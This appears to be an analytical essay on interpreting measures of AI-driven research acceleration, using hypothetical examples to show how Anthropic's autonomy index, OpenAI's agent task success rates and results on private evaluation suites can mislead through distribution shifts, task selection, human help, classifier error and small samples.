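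Steady progress could produce a rise from 1% to 26% in five months, even though it looks like a sudden leap. Suppose the independence with which Claude handles different pieces of work follows a normal distribution, and AL4 begins at a fixed point on that scale. For the share above that point to rise from 1% to 26%, the whole distribution must shift by about 1.7 standard deviations. Another shift of the same size would raise the share to about 85%. The share would grow by 25 points in the first period and 59 in the second, although the underlying pace was constant.

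The index also depends on what counts as one piece of work. If Claude leads nine one-hour jobs and a person leads one 40-hour job, Claude leads 90% of the jobs but only 18% of the hours.

A 26% share also doesn't translate directly into a research speed. In a hypothetical example, Claude leads 26% of the work (measured by the time it used to take), and that part now takes a tenth of the time. Another 10% takes as long as before, and the remaining 64% is collaborative. The work as a whole goes 1.4 times as fast if collaboration saves a tenth of the time on that 64%, and 2.2 times as fast if it saves half. Both Anthropic's "at least 1.5×" and METR's "about 2×" are compatible with the 26% figure.

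### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents now succeed more often at tasks of several lengths. It also claims that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Successes here include tasks completed with human help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. On a benchmark like MLE-bench, where the agent works alone, only tasks completed without help would count. The same model could therefore score very differently on the two kinds of test, even if both were accurate.

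Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI finds that they now delegate longer and higher-level tasks than before. An invented example shows why it helps to group the tasks by length.

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 72 of 90 succeed (80%) | 45 of 50 succeed (90%) |
| Long tasks | 2 of 10 succeed (20%) | 20 of 50 succeed (40%) |
| All tasks | 74% | 65% |

The agent improved on both short and long tasks, but its overall success rate fell because researchers gave it more long ones. Grouping tasks by length corrects for this shift, but not for changes in which tasks researchers choose within each group. For example, researchers may learn which long tasks an agent handles well and delegate more of those, which would raise its success rate on long tasks even if the agent stayed the same.

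Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also shift the result. If 50 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 of 70, or 71%, but the true rate could be anything from 50% to 80%. Classifier errors can make a real improvement look smaller. If the classifier misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a real rise from 50% to 80% would appear as a rise from 50% to 74%.

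OpenAI left out chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. This prevents one busy researcher from dominating a result, but a success rate near 50% from 50 independent sessions still has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The difference between two such points has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so small month-to-month changes at that sample size mean little.

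OpenAI presents all these measurements as preliminary. It says the amount of code its teams write is easy to count but hard to interpret, while success on researchers' tasks is closer to research progress but harder to measure and validate. Experiments per researcher also rose in 2026, for instance, but so did the available computing power.

Real work and curated suites both provide little evidence about whether a model can do high-level planning. Such planning accounts for only a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and people still set the research priorities. That share may understate how much of the work is planning, since planning may need fewer words than coding. But researchers still do most of the planning themselves, so agents' success on delegated tasks is weak evidence that they can plan. Curated suites usually leave planning out because it is hard to score automatically,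 so agreement between the two kinds of measure would not show that a model can do it.

### What a disagreement can show

The next table compares a hypothetical old model and new model on a company's easy, medium and hard suites. It uses the S-shaped curve that Mang and colleagues fitted to FrontierCS 2, without its term for run-to-run luck. The new model is 10 points stronger on that curve's scale for every kind of task. The last column gives the chance that it fails to beat the old model's score, assuming one run of each task and independent results.

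| Suite | Tasks | Old model | New model | Chance that the new model shows no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6 | 95% | 98% | 77% |
| Medium | 30 | 50% | 73% | 4% |
| Hard | 20 | 5% | 12% | 30% |

The company could easily find no progress on the easy suite, a large gain on the medium one and a slight gain on the hard one. The new model could then appear to have improved at only one kind of work, although it had improved equally at all of them. Uneven gains across suites are therefore weak evidence of different abilities, especially when some scores are near 0% or 100%.

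A reversal in the order of two models between suites is more informative. If a single ability determined every score, a suite's difficulty could shrink the stronger model's expected lead but not reverse it. A reversal must therefore come from chance, a real difference in what the models are good at, or differences in the conditions, such as the scaffold or the time limit.

An evaluator can check whether the reversal is due to chance by rerunning both models and calculating the uncertainty from the number of tasks. If the reversal remains, testing both models on new tasks of the same kind would show whether it reflects a difference in ability or only the particular tasks chosen. Outsiders can't do this with a company's private suites, and real work can't be rerun under the same conditions once the researchers have moved on. A company could make its results easier to interpret by running each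 new model and its predecessor on the same sample of past research tasks, with the same scaffold and no human help.
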